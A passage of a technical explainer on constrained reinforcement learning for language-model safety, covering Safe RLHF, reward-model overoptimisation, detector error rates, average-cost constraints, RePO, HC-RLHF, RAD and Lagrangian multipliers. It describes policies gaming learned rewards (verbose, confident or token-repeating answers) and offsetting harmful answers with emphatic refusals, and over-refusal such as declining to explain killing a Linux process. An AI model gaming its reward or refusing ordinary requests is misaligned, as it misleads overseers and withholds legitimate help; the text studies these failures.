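# Balancing safety penalties against task quality with constrained reinforcement learning

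## The two signals and the problem of weighing them

Constrained reinforcement learning trains a system to do as well as it can on one measure while keeping its average on a second measure under a stated limit. For a language model, the first measure is usually a quality proxy, a learned score that estimates how good a response is. The second comes from a safety detector, which scores or flags responses as harmful or deceptive. The detector may be a classifier, a cost model or a probe (a small classifier applied to the model's internal activations). Improving one measure often worsens the other, so someone has to decide how much quality to give up for how much safety.

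*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other answers in full and is better structured. An annotator should rank the full answer first for helpfulness and the refusal first for harmlessness. A quality proxy trained on the helpfulness ranking gives the full answer the higher score, and a detector trained on the harmlessness ranking flags it.

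Few people would want the quality proxy to outweigh the detector there. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a case from the early chat models in which a user asks how to kill a Linux process and the model refuses, on the ground that it cannot help to harm processes "or any other living being". If a detector reacts to the word "kill", the two signals disagree just as they did over the serial killer, but this time the detector is wrong. Lambert warns against blaming the training method alone for such refusals, since system prompts and the guidelines behind the training data also contributed.

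### How a language model learns from a score

A language model takes a prompt, x, and writes a response, y, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens gives the probability of the whole response, so the model defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, called the policy, π. Reinforcement learning samples responses from the policy, scores them, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

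The standard theory describes this as a Markov decision process. It has states, actions, probabilities of moving between states after each action, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The policy picks the actions, and the aim is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of discounted rewards.

For single answers, practitioners mostly treat the whole response as one action, though each token could be treated as an action, with the text so far as the state. Lambert's textbook explains that the reward arrives once, for the finished response, and that the response doesn't affect the next prompt, which comes from a dataset. The prompt is therefore the state, the response is the only action, and there are no later rewards to discount. This no longer holds for agents that call tools and read the results over many turns before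 anything scores them, so the multi-step theory applies again.

The score usually comes from a reward model. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model gives the responses scores r₁ and r₂, and predicts that the first will be picked with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). A response that scores 1 point higher has a 73% chance of being picked, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

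That formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, and a quality score has no natural zero. Because a safety limit needs a meaningful zero, Dai and colleagues had annotators label each response as harmful or harmless. They then added a term to their cost model's training objective that pushes the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless responses below it.

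The reference policy is the model that training starts from, which already writes competent answers. Most recipes penalize the trained policy for moving away from it. This KL penalty is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the trained policy's responses, multiplied by a strength β. If the reference policy gives a response a probability of 0.1 and the trained policy gives it 0.5, the log ratio is ln 5, about 1.61, and with β = 0.1 that response loses 0.16 points of reward. A smaller β lets the policy move further. According to Lambert, many recent runs that train reasoning on checkable problems don't use the penalty.

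Most policy updates use one of two algorithms. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) estimates how much better or worse each response did than a second network predicted. It raises or lowers the response's probability accordingly, but stops once that probability has changed by more than a set fraction, such as 20%, to limit how far one batch can move the policy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) doesn't use a second network. It samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation, so rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1 become −1, −1, +1 and +1.

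### The constrained problem

None of this has a place for a limit yet. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace the standard way of adding one to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. The book has nothing to do with language. Its publisher, Routledge, describes a single controller with several objectives, such as keeping delays and losses low while keeping throughput high. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more cost functions to the ordinary kind, each with a threshold that its expected total must not exceed. With a whole response as the single action and one cost, the problem becomes:

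maximise E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ d

R is the quality proxy, C is the cost of one response based on the detector's output, and d is the threshold. Both averages are over the prompts and the policy's own responses. A threshold is feasible if at least one policy can meet it.

A limit on expected cost does not guarantee that any single response is safe. Suppose there is no KL penalty and one dangerous prompt has two possible responses. The full answer has quality 3 and cost 1, the refusal has quality 1 and cost 0, and the limit d is 0.1. If the policy gives the full answer with probability p, its expected quality is 1 + 2p and its expected cost is p. The best choice within the limit is p = 0.1, which gives an expected quality of 1.2, compared with 1 for a policy that always refuses. The optimal policy therefore randomises, as Altman's theory allows, and gives the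 dangerous answer one time in ten.

The older approach multiplies the safety penalty by a hand-picked weight and subtracts it from the quality score, while constrained training adjusts a multiplier, λ, up or down until the penalty is within a set limit. The accuracy of the two signals limits how well either method can work.

### Overoptimisation

The quality signal is a learned score, and a policy that trains against it for long enough tends to find responses that score well without being good. Lambert mentions verbose, confident-sounding answers and the repetition of rare tokens that happen to raise the score. This is usually called overoptimisation, where the proxy keeps rising while real quality peaks and then falls.

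Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure the effect carefully. Human labels cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called "gold", in place of humans. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then trained a policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. Because the gold score defines true quality in this setup, they could measure true quality at any point in training. Much later work copies the method. Its weakness is that the gold model is itself a reward model, so the shape of the curves probably carries over to human judgement better than the numbers do.

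The gold score rose, peaked and fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Write s for the square root of the KL distance from the initial policy. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows s(a − b ln s), where a and b depend on the proxy. With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gold score peaks at s = e, about 2.72, which is a KL distance of 7.4. It is back to where it began at s = e², a distance of about 55. Everything the policy gained on the way up is gone by then, and the proxy still reports progress. (The value that the proxy has reached at the peak is its proxy point.)

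Larger proxies and more comparisons both gave better gold scores, although below roughly 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly beat chance. The KL penalty made training settle earlier on the same curve, much as stopping early would have, and did not improve the gold score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

Random noise in the proxy does not explain why quality falls instead of levelling off. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, each point gained on the proxy brings half a point of gold on average, so the gold score keeps rising on average. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes a related point with a simpler case, in which a proxy that is wrong by the same constant everywhere ranks all responses correctly and does no damage. The harm comes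 from errors that favour particular behaviours, because training makes those behaviours more common. Whether an imperfect proxy causes quality to rise and then fall therefore depends on what its errors reward.

Still, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the curve again for rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a grader checks off. In a run on medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy kept climbing to 72%.

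One remedy for overoptimisation is to collect fresh preferences on the policy's latest responses, retrain the reward model and repeat the process. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and a policy of 410 million. Repeating the process reduced overoptimisation. In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting level once the KL distance passed about 200, but by the fourth round it stayed positive even at high distances. The best variant pooled the preference data from every round and restarted the policy from the reference policy each time. However, the gains flattened after about three rounds, and every variant they tried still showed some overoptimisation.

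When they carried the overoptimised policy into the next round instead of resetting it, a better reward model could not repair it, and its average gold score never got above zero in the third and fourth rounds. These models are very small by current standards, so the details may not hold at scale, but the result is a reason to watch for the peak during training and not count on repairing the damage later.

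How far the policy can usefully go also depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the allowed KL distance or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. When the number of comparisons is the limit, going from 30,000 to 300,000 therefore raises the achievable gain by only about 11%. Allowing a larger KL distance than the data can support does not increase the gain and risks overoptimisation.

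### Two errors, and two signals that can cause them

A trained assistant can err by giving a harmful answer or by withholding a useful one. In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) sets separate limits on the share of harmful requests that the model assists with and the share of legitimate requests that it refuses. Detectors contribute to both errors, because a missed detection leaves a harmful answer with its full reward and a false alarm penalises a good answer.

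Recent detectors still miss harmful prompts and flag harmless ones. On a test set of jailbreak attempts, the guard model in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) missed 3.30% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 9.05% of the harmless ones. Of the prompts it flagged, 99% were harmful, largely because most of the test set was harmful. If 1 prompt in 100 were harmful in ordinary use and both error rates stayed the same, the results would be very different. Out of 10,000 prompts, the guard would flag 97 of the 100 harmful ones and 896 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so about nine in ten flags would be false.

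A detector's scores can also be too high or too low overall. A constant error does no harm in a quality proxy because it leaves the order of responses unchanged, but in a detector it can move the average across a threshold. Han used an open model of 4 billion parameters as the detector and set the limit on refusals at 0.10. On harmless requests, the detector's average refusal probability was 0.18, while the labelled rate was 0.02. Training therefore penalized refusals even though the policy was already well within the limit.

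Errors that differ from prompt to prompt are harder to deal with because no penalty weight removes them. The table shows three requests with invented scores. Refusing incurs no safety penalty for any of them, and the last column gives the penalty weight above which refusing scores better than answering.

| Request | Quality of full answer | Quality of refusal | Cost of full answer | Refusal wins above |
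|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to become a serial killer | 3 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 |
| How to kill a Linux process | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 8 |
| A harmful request in innocent wording | 4 | 1 | 0.3 | 10 |

A weight of 5 handles the first two requests correctly but lets the third through. A weight of 11 stops the third but leaves the Linux user without an answer, and a weight of 9 makes both mistakes. A multiplier that adjusts itself has the same problem, since it multiplies the same three costs. Slightly better signals would help. If the detector gave the third answer a cost of 0.4, any weight between 7.5 and 8 would get all three requests right. If the quality proxy gave that answer a 3 instead of a 4, any weight between about 6.7 and 8 would work.

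## Writing the safety requirement as a constraint

To make the limit E[C(x, y)] ≤ d a safety requirement, designers have to decide what C should measure and whether to limit its average. If they choose poorly, a policy can stay within the limit while giving many harmful answers. They also have to decide whether training should maximise quality or treat it as another requirement.

### A score or a flag

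The cost can be a real-valued score that rises with the severity of the harm, like the output of Dai and colleagues' cost model, or a flag that is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one. With flags, the average cost is the share of responses that the detector flags, so a threshold of 0.01 limits that share to 1%. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) use flags for this reason in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. In one of their test environments, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. It may step on lava in at most 1% of episodes and let its battery run low in at most 1%.

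A limit on a score is harder to interpret. Nobody can tell what an average cost of −4 means without looking at responses that score about −4, and even zero may mean little. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) trained their cost model only on comparisons of which response is more harmful. They left out the term that Dai and colleagues had added to fix the zero, so their model's zero is arbitrary. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, also used the standard objective for comparisons. Their cost model gave the reference policy an average cost of about zero and counted 55% of that policy's responses as safe. Only human labels could establish whether responses become harmful at zero.

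However, flags discard severity, so a mild insult and a working bomb recipe both count as 1. If all four responses to a prompt are harmful, their flags are identical and give GRPO, which compares responses to the same prompt, no basis for favouring the least harmful one. Severity scores of 2, 5, 9 and 20 would still favour the mildest response. Separate flags with separate thresholds recover some of the lost information, for example by allowing insults in 1% of responses but weapons advice in only 0.01%.

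### What has to hold

The table gives four requirements a designer might impose. Q(q) is the cost that a fraction q of responses do not exceed, so Q(0.9) = 5 means that 90% of responses have a cost of 5 or less. The number δ is the accepted chance of being wrong.

| What must hold | Formula | What training can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Every response is safe | C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt and every response the policy can give | Makes harmful responses rarer, but can't rule them out |
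| The average is within the limit | E[C] ≤ d | Estimates the average from each batch and corrects it |
| The average is within the limit, with high confidence | Pr(E[C] ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ | Aims below d, and a test on held-out prompts then accepts or rejects the policy |
| The whole distribution is no worse than the reference policy's | Q_π(q) ≤ Q_ref(q) for every q from 0 to 1 | Rewards improvements across the distribution, usually without certifying all of them |

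Most work limits the average safety cost across responses. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) treats safety on every response as the original problem and the limit on the average as a relaxation that others adopted because it is easier to compute. It is easier because the average is the sum of each response's cost times the policy's probability of producing it, so doubling a response's probability doubles its contribution.

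Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) build on this in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*. They show that a single number, the multiplier, determines the best policy, provided that some policy has an average cost strictly below the threshold. They describe the result as a soft constraint, because the multiplier sets how much harm counts against quality, and a high enough quality score can still outweigh the harm in a response.

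### How refusals offset harm

Averaging costs is a problem when they can be negative, because refusals can offset harmful answers. Suppose a policy gives 100 responses, of which 90 are refusals that score −5 and 10 are harmful answers that score +20. The average cost is (−450 + 200) / 100 = −2.5, so the policy meets a limit of 0 even though 10% of its responses are harmful. That share could rise to 20% before the average reached 0, or to a third if the refusals became more emphatic and scored −10.

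The table compares three ways of averaging the same 100 responses. The last column replaces each cost with max(C, 0), which sets negative costs to zero.

| Responses | Average score | Average flag | Average of max(C, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 refusals at −5, 10 harmful answers at +20 | −2.5 | 0.10 | 2.0 |
| The same, but refusals score −10 | −7.0 | 0.10 | 2.0 |
| The same as the first row, but harmful answers score +5 | −4.0 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
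| 95 refusals at −5, 5 harmful answers at +20 | −3.75 | 0.05 | 1.0 |

The average score improves most in the second row, where the harmful answers haven't changed. More emphatic refusals don't affect the flag, which changes only when the number of harmful answers falls. With a threshold of 0.01, all four policies fail. More emphatic refusals don't affect the average of max(C, 0) either. That average also falls when the harmful answers become milder, but it can no longer be read as a rate.

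Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this offsetting "safety compensation" and found it in trained models. A 7-billion-parameter model that Dai and colleagues had trained with a limit on average cost averaged −12.50 on test prompts, yet the cost model classified 9.4% of its responses as unsafe. A 3-billion-parameter model that Peng and colleagues trained in the same way averaged −6.92, with 23.3% of its responses classified as unsafe.

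Flags stop refusals from cancelling out harm, but the constraint still averages them over all prompts. Suppose 500 of 10,000 prompts are about weapons, and the policy answers 100 of those harmfully and everything else safely. It meets a 1% limit overall while giving harmful answers to 20% of the weapons prompts. *Cat-DPO* (Yang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained with a single measure of safety look safe on average but remain relatively unsafe in a minority of harm categories. It proposes a separate constraint for each category.

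### Requiring every response to be safe

Kim and colleagues derive the ideal policy for the case where no harmful response is acceptable. It is the reference policy with every harmful response removed and the probability of each remaining one multiplied by e^(R/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose β = 1 and the reference policy gives a harmful answer with probability 0.6, a refusal with an explanation with probability 0.3, and a bare refusal with probability 0.1. Their quality scores are 3, 2 and 1. Without the constraint, the best policy gives the harmful answer 83% of the time. With the constraint, it gives the explained refusal 89% of the time and the bare refusal 11%. The derivation assumes that the reference policy gives safe responses at least some minimum probability on every prompt, since otherwise there might be no probability on safe responses to rescale.

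Ordinary training can only approach this policy, because a language model gives every possible next token some positive probability. Every harmful response therefore has a small chance of appearing.

Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), by Peng and colleagues, turns the requirement back into an average that training can handle. Because max(C, 0) is never negative, its average is zero only if every response the policy can give has a cost C of zero or less. RePO therefore penalises this average and raises the penalty weight as long as any harmful responses appear.

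Unlike an ordinary multiplier, the weight never falls. The usual theory of multipliers requires a policy strictly inside the limit, which is impossible here because the average of max(C, 0) cannot be below zero. In theory the weight can grow without bound, but Peng and colleagues capped it at 15 for one model and 80 for the other to keep training under control. With a cap, a mildly harmful answer can still score higher overall than a safe one if its quality score is high enough.

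RePO splits each batch of responses by safety cost. It trains on quality alone for responses with a cost of zero or less, and on quality minus the weighted cost for the rest. A refusal that is already safe therefore earns no extra reward for being more emphatic.

Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Dai and colleagues' Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains directly on preference pairs, with separate stages for helpfulness and safety. All the methods started from Alpaca-7B or Llama 3.2 3B. Peng and colleagues measured quality and cost with the same models that guided RePO's training, and separately used GPT-4o to judge safety, mainly on prompts from other test sets.

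| Starting model | Method | Change in quality score | Average cost | Safe, by the cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
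| | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

RePO was the safest method on every measure and kept the quality score slightly above its starting level. GPT-4o still rated more than a quarter of RePO's responses unsafe, so it was far from making every response safe.

The comparison with Safe RLHF also doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of max(C, 0), though Peng and colleagues treat it as if it does. On Llama, they gave RePO a policy learning rate two and a half times as high as Safe RLHF's, and on Alpaca, they used a model that Dai and colleagues had already released.

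Their other experiment is better evidence for the offsetting problem. They trained Alpaca-7B on prompts where its average cost already met the limit even though nearly half its responses were unsafe, and repeated the training with five random seeds. At the end, about a third of each batch was still unsafe when they limited the average, compared with only a few responses out of 128 when they used RePO.

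### Being confident about the average

Even a designer who is content with an average never sees the true one, only the average over a sample of responses. The 2025 paper by Chittepu and colleagues introduced a method called HC-RLHF to deal with this. It sets some prompts aside before training and uses them afterwards to calculate an upper bound on the policy's average cost:

upper bound = sample mean + t · s/√n

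Here s is the standard deviation of the costs, n is the number of held-out responses, and t comes from Student's t distribution. For 90% confidence and a large sample, t is about 1.28. If the bound is within the threshold, HC-RLHF returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developers can go back to the earlier model.

Suppose the cost is 1 for a response the detector flags and 0 otherwise, the threshold is 0.01, and the detector flags 0.8% of held-out responses. With 1,000 responses, the upper bound on the flag rate is about 0.0116 and the policy fails, but with 4,000 the bound falls to about 0.0098 and the same policy passes.

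This calculation assumes that sample averages follow a normal distribution, which is doubtful when flags are rare. Chittepu and colleagues offer Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative, which requires only that costs be bounded. But it needs far more data: certifying a flag rate of 0.8% against a limit of 1% would take about 288,000 responses.

Training requires the mean plus K · s to stay within the threshold, which leaves a margin that makes passing the test likely. K is larger than necessary for the test alone because repeatedly adjusting a policy on the same prompts makes it look safer on those prompts than it will on new ones.

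The guarantee is that the chance of returning a policy whose average cost exceeds the threshold is at most δ. It applies to the cost model's scores and to prompts from the same distribution as before, so it doesn't cover users who change their wording to get around the detector.

It also does not prevent offsetting. The policy with 90 refusals and 10 harmful answers has a mean of −2.5 and a standard deviation of 7.5. On 4,000 held-out prompts, its upper bound would be about −2.35, which is well within a limit of 0. The training condition is stricter. With Chittepu and colleagues' settings and a batch of 64, K would be about 0.69, which gives −2.5 + 0.69 × 7.5 ≈ 2.7 and puts the policy over the limit. However, the standard deviation also rises when a few refusals are unusually emphatic, so penalising it is a crude way to penalise harm.

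In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned a policy that exceeded the limit. That is just enough to conclude, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 10%. But every policy passed the test, so the trials don't show whether the test would reject a policy that exceeds the limit.

Chittepu and colleagues also compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF at thresholds of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, with one run each. HC-RLHF met all five thresholds, while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12. When GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 100 test prompts for harmlessness, it preferred HC-RLHF's in 46% and Safe RLHF's in 29%.

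### Limiting the whole distribution

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* proposes a requirement called Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). It ranks each policy's responses from safest to most harmful and compares the trained policy's costs with the reference policy's at each point in the ranking. If the trained policy's cost is no higher at any point, the reference policy's costs have first-order stochastic dominance over the trained policy's. Safer refusals then couldn't make up for harmful answers that were worse than the reference policy's. The requirement would still permit a great deal of harm if the reference policy was harmful.

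Training enforces something weaker. RAD adds up the improvements across the distribution and requires the total to reach a target, κ:

∫ max(Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q), 0) dq ≥ κ

Parts of the cost distribution where the trained policy is worse add zero to the sum instead of reducing it. Suppose 90% of the reference policy's responses have a cost of 0 and 10% have a cost of 10. After training, the 90% have a cost of −12 and the 10% have a cost of 30. The total improvement is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, which meets a target of 10, although the cost of the harmful answers has tripled. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the sum alone does not certify dominance, but say that the parts where the policy is worse typically shrink towards zero as training converges.

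RAD can also give some parts of the distribution more weight. Equal weights correspond to the mean, while putting all the weight on the highest-cost tenth corresponds to conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost within that tenth. In the example, there would be no improvement under CVaR weighting, and the policy would fail.

Chittepu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with seven weightings and compared the results with Safe RLHF, using three random seeds. The cost model classified 93% of Safe RLHF's responses as safe, compared with 97% for CVaR weighting, 92% for equal weighting, and 88% with all the weight near a single point of the distribution. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF even though more of its responses were safe, so a lower average cost did not mean fewer harmful responses. The CVaR version also had a lower win rate than Safe RLHF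 on the quality score.

On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, GPT-4o-mini rated the CVaR version's answers better than Safe RLHF's in 28.6% of cases and worse in 24.9%, a gap smaller than the variation between seeds. A weighting that rises steeply towards the responses scored as most harmful did better, winning 28.0% of comparisons with Safe RLHF and losing 19.9%. Equal weighting did slightly worse than Safe RLHF. The benefit therefore seems to come from giving more weight to the worst responses, and the dominance requirement may add little on its own.

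### Which signal to maximise

All of these methods maximise quality within a safety limit. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, argue for another arrangement, in which training stays as close as possible to the reference policy and treats the learned scores as requirements. With one quality proxy and one safety cost, the problem becomes:

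minimise KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[R(x, y)] ≥ m and E[C(x, y)] ≤ d

where m is the average quality that the policy must reach. The case for this form rests on overoptimisation, since a policy that only has to reach m has no reason to push the quality proxy any higher. Gao and colleagues likened KL distance to a resource that the policy spends, and this form spends as little as it can.

In both forms, the best policy multiplies each reference probability by e^(aR − bC) and rescales the results to sum to 1. The forms differ in how a is set. When training maximises quality with a KL penalty, the designer chooses the penalty's strength β in advance, which fixes a at 1/β. When training minimises the KL distance, the designer chooses a target m for average quality, and training finds the value of a that reaches it.

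Suppose a harmless prompt has two answers, with quality scores of 1 and 2, and the reference policy gives each half the time. If training maximises quality with β = 0.1, the policy almost always gives the higher-scoring answer. With a target of m = 1.8, it gives that answer 80% of the time, equivalent to β ≈ 0.72. The target loses 0.2 points of quality if the higher-scoring answer is better, but if the proxy is mistakenly rewarding padding, the target limits how often the policy gives the padded answer.

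Choosing m is difficult. Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations, and used two automatic scores as proxies for quality. When they maximised either score alone, an average of other text measures rose and then fell. When they considered both scores together, the best combination differed from the two separate peaks. A target that works for quality alone may therefore be wrong once other requirements apply.

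They also consider requiring each score to equal its target exactly, because a minimum doesn't stop one score from drifting too high while the policy trains on another. Another option is to keep maximising the scores but cap each one, which preserves the familiar objective and adds protection against overoptimisation.

Maximising quality within a safety limit requires only one threshold, which a policy that refuses everything can usually meet. Adding a minimum quality can make the problem impossible to solve. In the earlier example of a dangerous prompt, an expected quality of 1.5 would require giving the full answer 25% of the time, which would raise the expected cost to 0.25, above the limit of 0.1. No policy meets both requirements, so a designer would have to relax one before training could converge.

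## A fixed penalty weight or a learned multiplier

A policy update needs one score per response, but the constrained problem has a quality score to maximise and a separate limit on average cost. The Lagrangian combines them by charging the policy for exceeding the limit:

L(π, λ) = E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ(E[C(x, y)] − d), with λ ≥ 0

We can see why this works by imagining an opponent who sees the policy and then picks λ to minimize L. If the average cost exceeds d, the opponent can make L arbitrarily low by raising λ. If the average cost is below d, the last term adds to L, so the opponent's best choice is to remove it by setting λ to zero. A policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the best policy within the limit.

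Training plays the opponent's part in small steps. With the policy held still, L changes by d − E[C] for each unit of λ, so lowering L means raising λ when the cost is too high and reducing it when the cost is low:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(average cost − d))

Here η is a step size. With η = 0.5 and d = 0.1, a batch with an average cost of 0.4 raises λ by 0.15, and one with an average cost of 0.05 lowers it by 0.025. The maximum keeps λ from going negative, because a negative λ would reward harmful responses. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that an earlier method for language models leaves out the maximum and so may not solve the original problem.

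A designer who uses a fixed weight picks λ once and doesn't update it. Whether λ is fixed or learned, the policy trains on the score R − λC, because the remaining term, λd, is the same for every response.

### The best policy for a given weight

For a fixed λ, the best policy has an exact formula. Define

π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^((R − λC)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any policy π and any one prompt, the average of R − λC minus the KL penalty can then be rearranged as

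β ln Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_λ)

Only the second term depends on π. It is zero when π equals π_λ and negative otherwise, so each λ has exactly one best policy.

Suppose a dangerous prompt has three possible responses, each equally likely under the reference policy. A full answer has quality 2 and cost 1, a partial answer that leaves out the dangerous details has quality 1 and cost 0, and a refusal has quality 0 and cost 0. Let β = 1 and d = 0.10. The last column of the table gives L for the best policy at each λ.

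| λ | Full answer | Partial answer | Refusal | Expected quality | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.58 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 42.2% | 42.2% | 15.5% | 1.27 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 21.2% | 57.6% | 21.2% | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| 2.88 | 10.0% | 65.8% | 24.2% | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3.5% | 70.5% | 25.9% | 0.78 | 0.65 |

Without a constraint, the policy gives the full answer about two times in three. Raising λ to about 2.88 brings the policy within the limit but lowers expected quality from 1.58 to 0.86. Most of the probability taken from the full answer goes to the partial one, which is 2.72 times as likely as the refusal at every λ because the detector gives both a cost of zero. At λ = 2.88, the full answer scores −0.88, less than the refusal, but the policy still gives it one time in ten. This is because the KL penalty discourages dropping any response that the reference policy gives.

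The update finds this λ quickly if training reaches the best policy each time. Starting from zero with η = 5, the first three updates take λ to 2.83, 2.85 and 2.87. In a real run, the policy moves only part of the way to the best policy between updates, so λ can overshoot and swing back and forth.

### The multiplier as a price

The final value of λ is the rate at which L would improve if the limit d were loosened. Relaxing d from 0.10 to 0.11 raises the best achievable value of L by 0.0283, which is 0.01 times a λ of about 2.83. Of that gain, 0.0127 comes from better quality and 0.0156 from a smaller KL penalty, since the policy no longer has to move as far from the reference policy. Reading λ as the quality lost to the limit would therefore overestimate the loss by more than a factor of two here.

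The learned multiplier rises as the limit d tightens. In the example, it is 5.28 at a limit of 1% and 7.59 at 0.1%, so each tenfold reduction in the limit adds about 2.3. If the multiplier ends at zero, the limit makes no difference, as would happen here with any d above 0.665.

### When some weight solves the problem

The table's last column also shows whether a weight solves the constrained problem. For any λ, the highest L is at least as large as the best result within the limit, because a policy within the limit is not penalized for exceeding it, so every number in the column is an upper bound on that result. The lowest bound is 0.608, at λ ≈ 2.88. The policy there has an expected quality of 0.858 and a KL penalty of 0.250, a difference of 0.608, so it reaches the bound exactly. When the lowest bound equals the best result, the problem has no duality gap, and searching for the right λ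 solves it.

Huang and colleagues prove that there is no gap if some policy meets the limit with room to spare, which is called Slater's condition. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024), which introduced SACPO, adds that the right λ then has a finite upper bound. The example shows why. A policy that never gives the full answer and splits its responses 73 to 27 between partial answers and refusals achieves 0.215 after the KL penalty and leaves 0.10 of the limit unused. At the right λ, this policy's L is 0.215 + 0.10λ, which cannot exceed 0.608, so λ is at most 3.93. If the limit were zero, no finite λ would be large enough, as with RePO.

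For tasks with many steps, such as those of an agent using tools, it is less obvious that there is no gap, because the expected total reward is not a concave function of the policy. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that there is still none, under the same condition and with bounded rewards. The proof uses the fact that averaging the rewards and costs of any two policies with the same weights gives the reward and costs of some third policy. The best reward, plotted against the limit, is therefore a concave curve, with no dips that a weighted sum would miss.

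All of this assumes that training can choose any policy whatsoever. A neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can match every policy to within a total difference in probability of ε, the resulting error is at most

(largest reward + λ · largest cost) · ε/(1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor and λ is the right multiplier for a slightly tighter limit. For a single response γ is zero, so with a largest quality of 2, a largest cost of 1, λ = 3 and ε = 0.01, the error is at most 0.05.

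That bound applies to the policies a network can represent, but training may not find the best of them. Their convergence proof assumes that reinforcement learning gets close to the best policy for every λ. They illustrated the difference with an agent that had to reach a goal by crossing either a short, unsafe bridge, allowed at most 1% of the time, or a long, safe one. When they computed the best policy exactly before each multiplier update, the gap effectively vanished. When they took a single gradient step instead, the gap shrank more slowly, but the agent still learned to take the safe bridge. With a very coarse policy, the agent could not learn the task at all.

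Language models have the same difficulty. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) note in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* that the problem is no longer concave when optimized over a network's parameters, and that ordinary primal-dual training does not guarantee a good last iterate. The exact formula can't replace training, because Z(x) sums over every response the model could write.

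Still, the formula can be a good guide. Huang and colleagues used it to predict, from the reference policy's responses, how much safer a 7-billion-parameter model would become at several values of λ. When they trained a model at each value, the measured improvements were close to the predictions. The same cost model produced both the predictions and the measurements, so the result shows how well training follows the formula, not whether the responses were harmless.

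### When a fixed weight is enough

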